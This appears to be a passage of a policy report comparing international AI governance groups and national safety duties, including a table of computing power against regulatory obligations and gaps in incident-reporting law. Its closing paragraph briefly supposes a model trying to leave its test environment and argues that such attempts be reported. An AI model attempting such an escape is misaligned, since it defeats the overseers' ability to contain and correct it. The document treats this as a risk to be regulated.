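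A similar mismatch appears in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, five from Latin America and the rest high-income OECD countries. None came from Africa, Southeast Asia or South Asia, so most of WAICO's future members had no part in drafting the treaty. American allies have joined more of the negotiations over international AI rules, but their domestic rules still differ from one another.

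Cooperation on supply overlaps much more with cooperation on testing than with law. Six of the ten governments behind the San Francisco Declaration belong to the institutes' network, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance. Cooperation on supply cannot have caused the cooperation on testing, because the network began 13 months before Pax Silica. A better explanation is that both grew out of older alliances and require technical skills that few governments have. India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE joined the supply group but not the network.

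Countries need compatible goods to share a supply chain and compatible methods to run a common test, but they don't need the same laws for either, which may partly explain the difference. Members of Pax Silica can trade chips while disagreeing about what developers owe the public. They would probably adopt shared rules only if some members made trade conditional on them, as the EU does for companies that sell in its single market.

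### Whether capable states promise more

| State or bloc | AI capability | Main duties for developers of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% of known computing power; the leading models | Voluntary early access for the federal government; a binding California law on catastrophic risk |
| China | 15% of known computing power; models some months behind | Security assessments and algorithm registration for services that can influence public opinion |
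| European Union | Part of the remaining 10%; home of ASML | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting, with fines |
| South Korea | Advanced memory chips | Extra duties for very large models, with small fines |
| Britain | A leading testing institute | No general duties |
| Kenya | Little computing power | Demanding duties, still in draft |

These cases show no simple link between AI capability and the strength of safety duties. The EU has far less computing power than the United States and much stronger duties, which suggests that governments regulate most readily when the rules mainly burden foreign companies. But weak capability alone does not produce strong rules. Britain is in a similar position to the EU and has no general duties, and the EU is the only one of Schwab and colleagues' twenty jurisdictions to require evaluations.

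Market size may explain more, since the EU can impose strict requirements before companies give up their European customers. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding rules with much less leverage over companies. If they pass those rules and developers comply, that would count against this explanation. India would be another good test because it has a very large market but has so far preferred flexible governance.

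Among groups, the pattern is more regular, with safety commitments generally weaker where there is more computing power. Pax Silica includes the United States, and so at least three-quarters of known computing power, but has no safety commitment. WAICO includes China, which has 15%, and has a general aim of reducing risk. The six governments behind the Paris Call have less than 10% between them and ask developers to be able to shut down models even during training. The EU also has less than 10% and has gone furthest, with binding law.

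This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because governments use different groups for different purposes. The United States works on testing through the institutes' network, so the lack of a safety clause in Pax Silica does not prove that the country opposes testing. But neither group requires the United States to act on a bad test result.

Hosting the leading developers does not guarantee thorough rules on incidents either. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and co-authors of California's law with the EU's AI Act, which found the same gaps in both:

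- no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report
- no duty to report near misses
- no means of giving an incident higher priority because the harm would be irreversible

Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the middle powers, which suggests that the gaps come from how legislators think about accidents rather than from a country's place in the AI industry. A government could close them without joining any group. For instance, it could require developers to report when a model tries and fails to leave its test environment. A law limited to actual harm would not require this report, even though the attempt is a warning.
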